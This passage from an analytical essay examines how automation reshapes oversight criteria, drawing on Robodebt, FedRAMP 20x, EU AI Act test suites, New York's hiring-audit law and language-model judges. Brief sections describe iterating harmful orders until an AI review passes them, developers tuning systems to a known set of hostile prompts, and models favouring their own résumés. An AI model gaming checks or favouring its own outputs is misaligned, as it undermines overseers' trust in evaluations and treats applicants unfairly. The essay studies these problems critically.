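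That reason has nothing to do with computers, so the objective criterion was probably not chosen to suit automation. The choice was still controversial. In the consultation replies published by the Danish Ministry of Employment, the trade union Krifa opposed the new right and asked for improvements to the pensions based on need.

Politicians planned from the start for Denmark's early retirement pension to be processed automatically, which makes it a good test of whether objective criteria are easy to write. *Digitaliseringsklar lovgivning i Danmark* (Røhl, Plesner and Motzfeldt, 2025) followed the pension from the political agreement to the first appeals. In 2022, applicants could retire one year early if they had worked for 42 years by the age of 61, two years early with 43, and three years early with 44.

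A year of work was hard to define. Danish employees pay into a compulsory pension fund, ATP, and their contributions depend on their hours, so the law uses contributions as a proxy for time worked. For 1971 to 1977, an adult who paid half of a full year's contributions gets credit for the whole year. From 1978, the threshold is two-thirds. Further rules cover apprentices, 16- and 17-year-olds, self-employed people, parental leave and work abroad, and a ministerial order adds 64 sections. A single threshold would have been far simpler, but it would have excluded people the politicians wanted to help. Røhl and colleagues write that rules can't be both simple and objective when they apply to complicated lives.

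Even Udbetaling Danmark, the authority that pays the pension, struggled with the rules. One of the national appeals board's guiding decisions covered five cases, and the board corrected the authority's interpretation in all of them. In one case, the authority had estimated an applicant's working hours in late 1977 by dividing earnings by 36.21 kroner an hour. The correct rate was 32.84 kroner, which gives more hours.

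The data was also incomplete. Far more applicants than expected needed old records from the National Archives. Staff there had to search largely by hand and could not lawfully give pension applicants priority. In November 2021, Parliament had to pass another law to allow this priority and provide 12.1 million kroner for the extra work.

A drafting mistake created a different problem. Recipients who earn above a certain amount get a smaller pension, so Udbetaling Danmark must assign their earnings to particular months. The national income register always shows the month in which pay became taxable, so pay for work done in March but received in April appears under April. ATP, which administers the pension, recommended using that month, and the ministry agreed in its published reply. But the bill was already before parliament, and nobody corrected its notes, which referred to the month the pay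 related to, in this example March. Officials later decided they had to follow the notes. Udbetaling Danmark can therefore automate these payments only provisionally, by assuming which month the earnings belong to.

Røhl and colleagues blame haste for much of this. The parties reached their agreement on 10 October 2020, public consultation ran from 4 to 18 November, and the ministry introduced the bill on the day the consultation closed. The new rules took effect on 1 January. The pension needed unusually old records, so other laws may be easier to automate, but they can face political deadlines too.

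### The legal objection

Gøtze, a law professor in Copenhagen, accepts that digital administration can be faster, more uniform and available at any hour, but he objects to making it the main reason for choosing fixed rules. He fears what he calls "squareization", in which laws have so few flexible terms that officials can no longer account for the differences between people. If a fixed rule turns out badly, officials can't adjust it in practice and have to wait for a new law, as they did with the archive records.

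He also criticises how the policy was made. The 2018 agreement did not go through the public consultation that a bill would, and the parliamentary ombudsman can't review it because it is a political matter. It isn't legally binding, but Danish parties keep such agreements.

His clearest example is about appeals in Denmark, which taxes property on its estimated value. In 2023 an agency began sending owners preliminary valuations from a new digital system, and many were obviously wrong. Owners can't appeal against a preliminary valuation, even though it may affect their tax, and must wait for the final one. The agency can reopen a case itself, but an owner can't make it do so. This changes who can contest the decision while leaving the criterion, the property's value, the same, and it makes errors of evidence harder to correct.

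Gøtze makes a legal argument and doesn't measure how much discretion Danish laws have lost. Fixed rules may also protect people from officials like the one who noticed the student's car. But his point about the missing explanation in bills is strong, because adding one would take little effort and parliament could still choose the fixed rule.

### Robodebt

In Australia, how much benefit someone could receive depended on their income in each fortnight. The tax office had figures from employers that usually covered a longer period, often a whole year. Robodebt compared these figures with what people had reported while on benefits. Where they differed and the person gave no acceptable explanation, the system spread the employer's total evenly over the period and recalculated the benefit.

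Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the remaining 13 on benefits with no income. The employer reports A$26,000 for the year. Divided by 26, that is A$1,000 a fortnight. Suppose also that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$200. (These benefit amounts are invented to keep the sums simple.)

| Each fortnight on benefit | Actual income | Averaged income |
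|---|---|---|
| Income | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due | A$500 | A$100 |
| Benefit paid | A$500 | A$500 |
| Apparent overpayment | A$0 | A$400 |

Over 13 fortnights, the system calculates a debt of A$5,200, although the person reported everything correctly and owes nothing. For someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight, averaging would give the right answer. The annual record is identical in both cases, so no program could distinguish the two people using that record alone.

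Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report on averaging for the official inquiry, explained in The Conversation that the method was especially unsuitable for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide. It also failed many people who didn't work standard full-time hours.

The department had used averaging before, but relatively seldom and usually with the recipient's agreement, according to LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales. According to part of the inquiry's report reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, averaging now applied automatically unless the person supplied other information that the department accepted, and the expected savings depended on taking compliance officers out of most cases. People had to disprove a debt that could date back to the 2010–11 financial year, for which they might no longer have payslips.

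The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, traced the scheme to a Department of Human Services proposal that the social services minister put forward as a budget measure in 2015. The commission found that the way the scheme used averaging gave inaccurate results and did not comply with the law on calculating income. SBS reported that the commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

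There had been repeated warnings about the scheme. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, many tribunal decisions rejected income averaging while the scheme was running. The commission also heard that officials had ignored serious questions and advice about whether the scheme was lawful, according to The New Daily (2023). The scheme ended only after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019.

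By then the government had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. It had collected about A$751 million of this, and in 2020 it agreed to repay that money with A$112 million in interest.

On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million in compensation. Garbutt-Young reported in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people had registered for a share. That is an average of A$3,800 each. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says that people who chose a fixed payment should get it between October 2026 and March 2027. Payments to those who asked for an individual assessment are not due to start until mid-2028.

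### Which case was drift

For recipients who found their old payslips and got the debt cancelled, the department could fairly have described averaging as a change of evidence, a way of estimating fortnightly income. For everyone else, the average decided the case, so in practice the criterion became average income. This could create a false debt even when the tax record was accurate. The department relied on averages because it could match annual figures automatically, and it would not have needed them if it had had reliable fortnightly pay records, so the change of criterion was a case of reshaping.

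It was also drift. Officials knew about averaging and had heard doubts about its legality, but they had no authority to replace the income test in the law. Parliament did, and it left the test unchanged. Approving a budget measure for its savings is different from deciding that people with uneven earnings should repay money they don't owe. The case is unusual because the general argument concerns changes that nobody notices, whereas recipients and tribunals objected to this one for years. Better records of who had approved it would not have helped unless someone in charge had acted on those objections.

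The party that proposed Denmark's early pension had campaigned on the criterion, so this was not a case of drift. But a vote in parliament doesn't always show that anyone considered a criterion on its merits. Under the Danish agreement, each member is asked to read the assessment of how a bill will work, which seems optimistic because few members can study the technical notes to every bill. A more realistic standard is that the minister or the parties' negotiators understood which cases would change, and that the bill made this clear enough for other members to object.

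The rule on which month's earnings count fell short of that standard. Parliament passed a bill whose notes contradicted the ministry's own published view. The mistake made the pension harder to automate, so this wasn't drift either. But parliament could in the same way pass a proxy that a developer had chosen for convenience, especially after a two-week consultation.

Writing the new criterion into law can also take away a remedy. The Federal Court could find Robodebt unlawful because the law still required a test of fortnightly income. If parliament had replaced that test with an annual average, the worker in the example would have faced the same debt of A$5,200, and a tribunal would probably have had to uphold it. Hauliers who objected to Denmark's low-emission rules got their exception from parliament before the new law passed. People who learn of a change only when they receive a demand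 for payment have missed that chance, so the notes need to describe beforehand who will get a different decision.

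## Security and AI compliance as machine-readable evidence

A benefits agency can check many claims against government records, but in a security review, the company being reviewed supplies most of the evidence. Since 2011, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) has run the security review for cloud services used by US government agencies. For most of that time, companies described their security in prose. FedRAMP is now replacing much of that prose with data that software collects and checks, and it has also changed the review criteria.

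### From security plans to indicators

Under the older process, Rev5, a company writes a System Security Plan describing how it meets each control that applies to its service. A control is a requirement from a catalogue kept by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An independent assessor checks the plan against the service, and a federal agency decides whether to authorise the service. Teuscher (2025) writes in *Automating the RMF*, a field study of the new process, that these plans often run to 800 or 1,000 pages.

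The new process, FedRAMP 20x, began as a pilot in 2025. It replaces the control-by-control account with a few dozen Key Security Indicators, short statements of what should be true of a secure service. FedRAMP (2025) explained that software could do most of the assessment of a simple cloud service continuously if companies no longer had to write about each control. Because the change was made for the sake of automation, it counts as reshaping wherever an indicator would decide a case differently from the controls it replaced. But it was a deliberate policy, since the law behind FedRAMP calls for automated security assessments and the programme published draft indicators for comment.

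FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) gives the current timetable. The Consolidated Rules for 2026, released in June, cover both Rev5 and 20x and become mandatory on 1 January 2027, including for services already certified under Rev5. FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 applications after 11 June 2027. It announced the first full 20x certification in Class C, one of its security levels, only in November 2026, according to its changelog (FedRAMP, 2026), so most experience with 20x still comes from the pilots.

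### One indicator, before and after

Suppose a company runs 400 servers, only 20 of which should accept connections from the public internet. Under Rev5, the company might write in its plan that firewalls block all traffic except what a named team has approved. An assessor would read this, interview the team and perhaps inspect the settings on 25 servers. If an engineer had opened one extra server by mistake, the assessor would have a one-in-sixteen chance of picking it. If the mistake happened a week after the assessment, the plan would read the same as before.

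Under FedRAMP 20x, a program can read the firewall settings of all 400 servers and report a failure if more than 20 accept public connections. In the second pilot, companies had to run such checks at least every three days for services of moderate impact, according to Amazon Web Services' guide *Deep dive into FedRAMP 20x Key Security Indicators*. At least every three months, they also had to carry out the checks that a machine couldn't do.

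The company must also show that the firewall works. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), the current rules for assessments, separates evidence that security measures are in place from evidence that they are effective. The company can provide the first by letting the assessor see how it deploys the firewall rules, and the second by supplying figures on the traffic they block. The assessor has to examine the technical measures themselves, not just documents or screenshots.

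An automated check can also be wrong. If the program has lost permission to read some servers and treats missing data as a pass, it will report success even if those servers are open. It will also miss any server that isn't on the company's list. FedRAMP's *Phase 2 Pilot Assessment* therefore told assessors to find out whether each check would fail when it should, whether anyone had tested this, and whether the automatic inventories were accurate. An assessor could test a check by opening a server on purpose and seeing whether the program reports it.

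So far this is mostly a change of evidence, but the indicator's wording changed too. In the first pilot, companies had to "Configure ALL information resources to limit inbound and outbound traffic." In FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026), machines are instead "persistently reviewed" to ensure that they are "appropriately configured" to limit traffic. A company with perfect firewalls that nobody reviews would have met the first version but fails the second, while one that constantly reviews its firewalls and sometimes finds a mistake might meet the second but fail a literal reading of the first.

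The newer wording is arguably better, since large systems change every day and a company that finds its mistakes is safer than one that has avoided them by luck. But someone still has to decide what "appropriately" means, and that is often whoever writes the company's compliance test. One engineer might fail any server that accepts public connections, while another allows those on the port used for secure web traffic, so two services can both pass after being tested differently.

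Drift is more likely here than in FedRAMP's published rules, because an engineer can set a criterion in a line of code that no manager or assessor reads. In its review of the second pilot, FedRAMP (2026) listed code review by the assessor among the practices that had sped up its own reviews. Having assessors read the code would also help catch choices like this one.

### What happened in the pilots

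Teuscher led several cloud products' submissions to the first pilot. At that stage there were 51 indicators, and companies marked each one true, false or partial. One or two full-time engineers did the work, using AI tools and evidence from earlier audits. Teuscher found the biggest improvements in assessment and authorisation, where a machine-readable file replaced long written reports, and live dashboards replaced evidence collected for a single date.

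This is useful testimony from someone who had also been through a Rev5 assessment, but the study doesn't measure the time or cost of either process for the same product. Teuscher had previously worked for a company that sells compliance software, and the products already had well-organised security. Companies without these advantages might find the new process harder.

In one of Teuscher's examples, a company changed its system with the review in mind. The team wanted its government service to run entirely in containers, which are self-contained packages of software, so that it would have no operating systems to maintain. One security scanner normally needed its own server, but the team found a way to run it in a container too, which saved a lot of compliance work later. Power's account of auditing describes organisations that similarly change so that auditors can check them. In this case,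 the change probably also made the service safer, because it left attackers fewer ways in.

Teuscher notes that the first pilot's initial indicators also left out the control families on maintenance, storage media and physical security. The pilot was for software running on someone else's approved cloud, so the company under review usually had no data centre of its own to secure. Leaving out physical security would have mattered much more for a company with its own machines.

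By the second pilot, automated checks had to cover at least 70% of the indicators. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 2* lists 61 indicators for services of moderate impact, so a company had to automate at least 43 and could leave the rest to people. The quota counts every indicator equally, so a company can meet it by automating the easiest 43 and then has little reason to spend money on harder checks.

FedRAMP received 14 qualifying submissions in that pilot. It reported that companies were glad to escape "the tyranny of checkbox compliance" and no longer raced to finish paperwork before an audit. Assessors liked working more closely with companies but were unsure how deeply to test. To make the pilot more flexible, FedRAMP had let assessors review systems whose owners they had advised in the previous two years. That was reasonable for an experiment, but it makes the pilot weak evidence of how independent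 assessments will be in routine use.

### What telemetry can't show

FedRAMP justifies the change by arguing that a written account describes what a company intends, while telemetry, the data a system records about its own operation, shows what is happening. It tells assessors in its guidance that documentation "cannot prove that a measure exists or works", though it still wants documentation as a guide to what to inspect. The argument is convincing for firewalls, encryption and access rights, because these are computer settings, and reading them all is better evidence than a paragraph about them.

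Staff training is harder to check automatically. In the first pilot, companies were asked to ensure all employees received security awareness training, which a program can check from attendance records. A dashboard might show that 490 of 500 employees have finished the course, but not whether a developer who finds a leaked password would know what to do. The company could send staff fake phishing emails and count the clicks, which comes closer to testing how they would act but covers only one kind of mistake.

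FedRAMP's 2026 rules require companies to keep reviewing whether their training is effective, not just whether people attend, and this includes role-specific training for people in high-risk jobs. AWS lists the training indicators among those that rest entirely on documented processes. FedRAMP also asks companies to review and demonstrate executive support for their security goals, which server settings cannot show. On training, the programme moved away from attendance even though it was easier to automate, so pressure from automation does not always determine the requirements.

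Judgement during an incident is another example. Logs can show that an engineer shut down an account 12 minutes after an alert, but someone who understands the system has to judge whether the shutdown was sensible or needlessly cut off a hospital. FedRAMP accepts that some findings need technical judgement, and tells assessors to ask engineers about design choices and then test their explanations. Those conversations take time, so they may be the first thing cut if buyers come to expect assessments as quick as the automated checks.

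### Turning the EU AI Act into pass marks

FedRAMP could write indicators with automation in mind, but companies covered by the EU's AI Act have to work with a law that uses phrases such as "appropriate levels" of robustness. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) turns the Act's main technical duties for high-risk systems into 43 automated checks, some run before developers release a new version and others while the system is in use. Paul and Nandy expected those duties to apply from August 2026, but the EU has since postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

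For robustness, the software attacks the AI system with a set of hostile prompts and measures how often it resists. The pass mark is

pass mark = max(floor, claimed level − tolerated loss)

The claimed level comes from the company's own technical documentation, and the floor from a published benchmark or a standard. If the company claims that its system resists 95% of attacks, and the tolerance is 3 percentage points and the floor 90%, the system must resist at least 92% to pass. If the company had claimed only 92%, the pass mark would be 90% rather than 89%, because it can't go below the floor. A company can therefore make the test easier by claiming less, but only down to the floor, so it matters a great deal who sets the floor.

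Paul and Nandy acknowledge that experts currently choose the floor, the tolerated loss, and the statistical thresholds for human oversight and fairness. Their software records each number with its justification, so an assessor can dispute it. This is an advantage over an auditor who applies an unstated personal standard, and over Danish bills that replace judgement with a fixed number without an explanation of what is lost.

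The main trial used a chatbot that gave advice in a regulated field and answered 12,000 queries a day. A team of lawyers and engineers took 72 hours to audit it by hand and confirmed eight problems. The automated process found the same eight in 18 hours, and people spent 14 of those hours reviewing the failures it had flagged. On a second system, which wrote marketing text, the automated process found all four problems that the manual audit had found.

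One of the eight problems shows why frequent checks are useful. The company rebuilt the chatbot's document collection every week without reassessing the risks. Over six weeks, three rebuilds raised the rate of made-up answers from 3.2% to 7.1% on a fixed set of 500 questions. The software detected the first rebuild because the documents' hash had changed, whereas an audit at the start of the period would have found only the lower rate.

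The comparison is limited to two systems, and the people who designed the checks also ran the evaluation. The paper doesn't report how many of the flagged failures were false alarms, or whether the checks were final before the manual audit's results were known. A fairer test would give finished checks to a team that had never seen the system and compare its results with those of two separate manual audits, since human auditors also miss things.

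The check on human oversight relies on a number that looks more precise than it is. The Act requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively. The company reviewed 50 of the chatbot's 12,000 daily answers, which the software flagged as far too few to detect a 5% deviation in quality with 95% confidence. At that confidence level, the company would need 59 reviews to find at least one bad answer when 5% are bad, but about 370 to estimate the share of bad answers to within 5 percentage points. Meeting either target would not establish that the reviewers would recognise bad advice or could stop it in time.

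The fairness check has a similar weakness. It varies details such as a customer's implied age or income and compares eight features of the replies, including how cautious they sound and how many figures they contain. The system passes if none of these features differs statistically significantly between groups. But small tests rarely find significant differences, so a company could pass more easily by sending fewer queries, unless the rules set a minimum number.

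The software leaves people to decide whether the Act classes a system as high-risk, run the company's quality management, handle the formal conformity procedure and registration, and interpret much of the contract with the supplier of the underlying model. Paul and Nandy also warn that a pass covers only the criteria someone has encoded. Regulators and courts can still apply the Act's own words, so the legal criterion hasn't changed. But if a company releases whatever passes, the encoded criteria determine which systems reach the public, at least until somebody complains.

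### A shared file format

Compliance tools can exchange results more easily if they use the same format. NIST's Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) provides standard files for listing controls, describing how a system meets them, and recording test results and repairs. FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), part of a preview of the new rules, required agencies' compliance tools to read and write OSCAL. Germany's information security office is also adopting the format. Muth and Margraf (2026), in *Reverse Engineering Compliance*, warn that German companies could convert outdated security documents into OSCAL without correcting their errors. They propose first comparing each document with a verified map of the company's systems.

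*Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (Cilla Ugarte, Patricio Guisado and colleagues, 2026) extends OSCAL to AI, adding fields for each threshold and the reason for it. The lead author's company develops the software. The researchers tested it on a well-known set of 1,000 German credit records, using the ratio between the rates at which women and men received a given outcome. The ratio had to exceed 0.80 to pass, and the results table gives 0.818. But the paper also gives rates of 35.16% for women and 27.68% for men, which make a ratio of 0.787, below the threshold.

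Those two rates match the shares of women and men whom the dataset labels as bad credit risks. For good risks, the rates are 64.84% and 72.32%, and the ratio is 0.897. The same records can therefore pass or fail depending on which outcome the software counts as positive. A valid OSCAL file could contain any of these ratios.

### New York's impact ratio

New York City has made a ratio of this kind part of its hiring rules. Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human discretion in hiring and promotion. Employers may use such a tool only if it has had an independent bias audit within the past year. They must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates who live in the city.

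The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations of the two. Suppose a tool screens 400 men and 300 women and selects 120 men and 72 women for interviews. The selection rates are 30% and 24%, so the impact ratio for women is 24 ÷ 30 = 0.80. If a tool scores people instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median.

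The ratio doesn't show whether the tool picks people who can do the job. It leaves out age and disability, and it can't include people who never saw the advertisement. Auditors may exclude groups that make up less than 2% of the data, and candidates whose sex or race is unknown are left out of the calculation. An employer could also raise the ratio in this example to 1 by cutting the number of men interviewed to 96, without interviewing any more women.

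Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.50 and keep using the tool without breaking that law, although other laws against discrimination still apply. US regulators have treated ratios below 0.8 as a warning sign since 1978, so using the measure here is not a case of reshaping oversight to suit modern software. The law is still a useful test of what happens when a broad concern about bias becomes a simple calculation.

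Few employers seem to have published an audit report. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers, where they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Many of the other employers may not have used a covered tool, or may have decided the law didn't apply to them, and an outsider can't tell which. The city's rules define a covered tool narrowly, so an employer whose recruiters give a score no more weight than other factors may be exempt.

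Lara Groves and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Auditing Work* (2024), after interviewing 16 experts and practitioners. Most companies considered their tools exempt, and auditors had great difficulty getting data from employers and software vendors. People in the field also disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor.

The state comptroller examined the city's enforcement in *Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025). The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. When the auditors made test calls about these tools to the city's helpline, three-quarters were misrouted.

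Most of these problems arose because employers decided for themselves whether an open-ended standard covered them, and hardly anyone checked. The simplicity of the ratio was not the main cause. More machine-readable evidence might have helped. If employers had been required to list every hiring tool in a public register, with their reasons for treating any as exempt, the city could at least have counted the exemptions and inspected a sample.

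### Learning what passes

People can use even accurate, well-enforced checks to learn how to pass them. Peterson makes this argument about governments that use AI to review their own decisions. After an election, a new government inherits the stable criteria that made earlier decisions easy to defend. It can draft a harmful order, see whether the review flags it, and reword it until a version gets through.

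In the simplest version of Peterson's model, the chance that at least one harmful measure succeeds is

1 − (1 − *ρψ*)^*M*

where *M* is the number of attempts, *ρ* is the chance that one attempt is both harmful and passes the review, and *ψ* is the chance that it then stays in force long enough to matter. Suppose *ρ* is 2% and *ψ* is 50%, so each attempt has a 1% chance. Ten attempts succeed at least once with a probability of about 10%, and 200 attempts with a probability of about 87%. Stable feedback can make matters worse by raising *ρ*, because officials learn from each refusal.

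In the model, early steps towards standard procedures can reduce the total risk because they expose open abuse, but later ones may increase it. Peterson separates auditability, which lowers the risk by helping outsiders see what officials did, from standardisation, which raises it by making the test predictable for the officials who use it. Reforms often bring both. Possible safeguards are limiting the number of attempts, separating the people who run the review from those who carry out the policy, and making decisions quick to challenge.

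The model is not based on data, and its results depend on its assumptions. Peterson acknowledges that clearer rules might shrink the grey area in which harmful measures can pass, which could cancel the effect. The argument is also weaker where the software only advises, or where few people can see its feedback. But Peterson does identify a check that human reviewers provide and a program doesn't, since an official who receives the same suspicious order for the fifteenth time may refuse to handle it or tell a journalist.

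Peterson writes about governments, but companies also learn what will pass a check. For a firewall check this is mostly harmless, since the easiest way to pass is usually to close the open server. The danger grows when the check is a less direct measure of what it is meant to ensure. A company that learns that attendance records are enough may buy the shortest training course. A developer who can run the same 200 attacks before every release can block those 200 and leave the system vulnerable to others.

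An assessor can keep some attacks secret to check whether a system's developers have just learned the test. If the system resists 95% of the published attacks and 93% of equally difficult secret ones, learning the test has done little harm. If it resists only 60% of the secret ones, its developers have mostly learned the test. The assessor would have to replace the secret attacks regularly and retire each one before telling the company whether it had succeeded.

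## Whether language models remove the pressure

Most of the criteria described so far changed because a program could use a date, a billing code or a ratio but could not interpret a paragraph. Language models can interpret paragraphs, so the argument's first premise, that automated systems handle only some kinds of evidence well, may be out of date. If it is, organisations no longer need to rewrite their criteria to suit the software.

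But the pressure could also move elsewhere. People who no longer have to fill in fixed fields may learn to write in whatever way gets better results from the model. Or organisations may prefer criteria that make the model easy to score in training and testing.

### The case that the premise has expired

The strongest models of 2026 can read a long file of letters, bank statements and photographs and apply a loosely worded standard to it. If fire inspectors went back to writing reports in prose, such a model could pick out the one that mentions a locked kitchen on the escape route. A grants agency could give it the letters that caseworkers read and ask whether the household is in hardship now, instead of relying on last year's taxable income as a proxy. A language model that accepts images could consider the breast cancer photographs that Instagram's classifier removed together with their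 captions and the exception for health campaigns.

Platforms also no longer need thousands of labelled examples before software can apply a new rule. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes putting a platform's written policy into the prompt, the model's instructions, so that staff can change a rule by editing the text. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that applies whatever policy a developer supplies and explains each decision.

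When Palla and colleagues added facts and examples to a set of moderation policies, the model's accuracy rose on average, though some categories gained more than others. An organisation that sees this result has a reason to keep detailed exceptions in its policies instead of removing them to suit the model.

Language models may also make it easier to argue for keeping evidence that people find too long to read. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates company reporting, is considering cutting some disclosures, partly because filings have become so long. In Bloomberg Government's *Investors, Companies Capitalize on AI-Parsed Financial Filings* (2026), Andrew Behar of the shareholder group As You Sow objects that investors can now handle much more information. If Behar is right, better software is a reason to ask companies for more prose.

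### Turning a policy into a prompt

Palla and colleagues at Spotify tested how much a policy's wording matters. Moderators at a large music platform had labelled 2,115 requests that users typed to create playlists. The researchers reported results for six labels, including hate, self-harm and "not violating". They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, several versions of the same policies. One version used bullet points and sections, one was concise, one was wordy, and another differed from the original mainly in its punctuation.

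The model agreed with the moderators most often when given the version with bullet points and sections, and least often when given the wordy one. So extra content helped the model, unless it was only extra words that added little, which made its results worse. Changing the file format, for example from plain text to XML or JSON, also affected accuracy.

The concise and repunctuated versions had almost identical accuracy, 78.97% and 78.90%, but led to different decisions on some requests. Equal accuracy, like equal approval rates, doesn't mean the individual decisions were the same. Two prompts that each get 789 of 1,000 requests right could still disagree on as many as 422. Some of the disagreement between the two versions may have occurred because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

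A platform would be reshaping its policy if it dropped an exception for satire because the model kept misjudging satire. Rewriting the policy as bullet points isn't necessarily reshaping. If the new layout brings the model's decisions closer to the moderators', the platform has explained the same criterion better. Palla and colleagues warn that policy writers may start to favour whatever a model processes well, and that platforms may end up with similar, simpler rules. They compare this to American television in the 1950s and 1960s, when a shared code made local stations more alike. Their experiment doesn't test this prediction, since it measured how the model responded to policies and not how people wrote them.

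Moderation decisions could drift as engineers edit prompts. An engineer who tidies up a prompt to raise its accuracy may change which posts come down, and hardly anyone would take a change of punctuation to a policy committee. Palla and colleagues recommend keeping a history of every edit and the reason for it, much as programmers do with code, though they admit that documenting every small change would be a burden. To find out which decisions had changed, someone would also have to run the old and new prompts on the same posts.

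Neumann and colleagues are more concerned about online communities whose volunteers write and debate their own rules. If a model applies those rules, members may reword them to stop the model misreading them. Some moderators may keep the prompt secret so that people can't evade it, and members would then read a different rule from the one the model applies. Volunteers who stop judging posts may also lose the knowledge they need to revise the rules. The community doesn't fully control the result either, because models are supposed to give their developer's instructions priority over a user's. These are arguments rather than findings, but a community could check the most important one, that members will reword rules to suit the model, by comparing its rules before and after it adopts a model.

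### What model judges prefer

A model may understand a policy and still respond to features of a text that are irrelevant to the policy. Researchers have studied this in models that compare answers written by other models, a setup called LLM-as-a-judge. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five judges from 2025 or earlier. Each judge saw a question and two answers, and could pick one or call a tie.

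In one test, both answers had the same content, but one was in plain prose and the other used markdown formatting, such as headings, bullet points and bold type. In another, one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better. A fair judge should have called every pair a tie. Soumik scored each judge by taking the share of pairs in which it chose the markdown or longer answer and subtracting the share in which it chose the plain or shorter one. A judge that picked markdown in 80 of 100 pairs, plain prose in 4 and a tie in 16 would score 0.76.

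| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

Markdown may be easier to read, so Soumik also asked two people to judge 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five models chose it 73% to 97% of the time. With so few pairs, the human figure could easily be off by 15 points or more. The models at the top of that range clearly had a stronger tendency to choose markdown than these two people did, but the model at 73% may not have.

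The results on length are less worrying. When Soumik cut an answer short so that the longer one was more complete, all five judges preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time. The order of the answers hardly mattered, with scores of 0.04 or less, although earlier studies had found that judges favoured whichever answer they saw first. That bias may not be gone, because Soumik also cites a 2026 benchmark in which eight of nine judges tended always to pick the first answer.

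Soumik had the judges reason step by step, score each answer on five criteria and repeat the comparison with the answers in reverse order, counting differing verdicts as a tie. On 400 comparisons that people had already judged, this raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with them by 11.5 percentage points to 69.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5 points to 71%. Step-by-step reasoning alone raised Claude's agreement by 7.3 points, so at least part of the improvement didn't depend on splitting a broad standard into fixed criteria. This supports the view that the pressure can disappear.

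Developers can also try to train these preferences away. *FairJudge* (2026) describes a judge trained on altered copies of the same case so that it learns to ignore position, length and format. It also learns to give consistent verdicts whether it scores one answer or compares two. This may work well for biases developers know about, since they have to choose what to alter in the copies.

A preference for machine-written text is harder to remove, because the style is spread through the whole document. In an experiment reported in *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024), models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 chose between pairs of goods and favoured those that a language model had described. Those models are now several generations old.

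*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) studied a more consequential choice, between job applicants' résumés. It found that models preferred résumés they had written to those written by people or other models, even after controlling for content quality. An early abstract, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025), put this bias at 68% to 88% across major models. The researchers revised the paper in June 2026, so the range may have changed. Soumik's results were more mixed, and the judges did not always favour answers from their own model family.

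If the effect is as large as the early abstract suggests, two equally qualified applicants could get different results because only one of them used the employer's model to polish a résumé. The employer would then be selecting partly for a style that nobody at the company had chosen, even though its stated criterion would still be ability to do the job.

In most of these experiments, a model picks the better of two texts, whereas many reviews decide whether a single file meets a standard. A slight preference for bullet points can decide between two equal applicants, but it may not change the decision on a household that is plainly in hardship. The results therefore apply most directly to hiring, tenders and other competitions. A better way to test pass-or-fail reviews would be to give the model the same grant application in several styles and count how often its decision changes.

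### Companies that write for machine readers

Companies were adapting their prose to software years before today's language models existed. Listed American companies file annual and quarterly reports with the SEC, and investment firms use programs to download and analyse them in bulk. According to NBER's *Corporate Reporting in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), machine downloads rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016, and their share of all downloads rose from 39% to 78%.

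Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2020) examined 324,607 of these reports in *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening?* to see whether the wording had changed as a result. Their test relied on a change in 2011, when the finance researchers Loughran and McDonald published a list of words that are negative in a financial context. Many programs then used the list to score a report's tone. An older list from Harvard was meant for general English, and nearly three-quarters of its negative words, such as "liability", aren't usually bad news in finance. Companies should have used fewer words from both lists if they had simply become more cheerful, but avoided mainly the words on the new list if they were writing for the programs.

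After 2011, companies with many machine downloads cut back on words from the new list but not on those from the Harvard list. A one-standard-deviation rise in machine downloads was associated with a drop of 0.09 to 0.11 percentage points in the share of listed words, about 5% of the average. In a 40,000-word report, that would mean using about 760 listed words instead of 800. Use of some Harvard words rose slightly, which suggests managers were replacing listed words with synonyms. Across all companies, the words whose use fell most in percentage terms included "restatement", "misstatement" and "declined".

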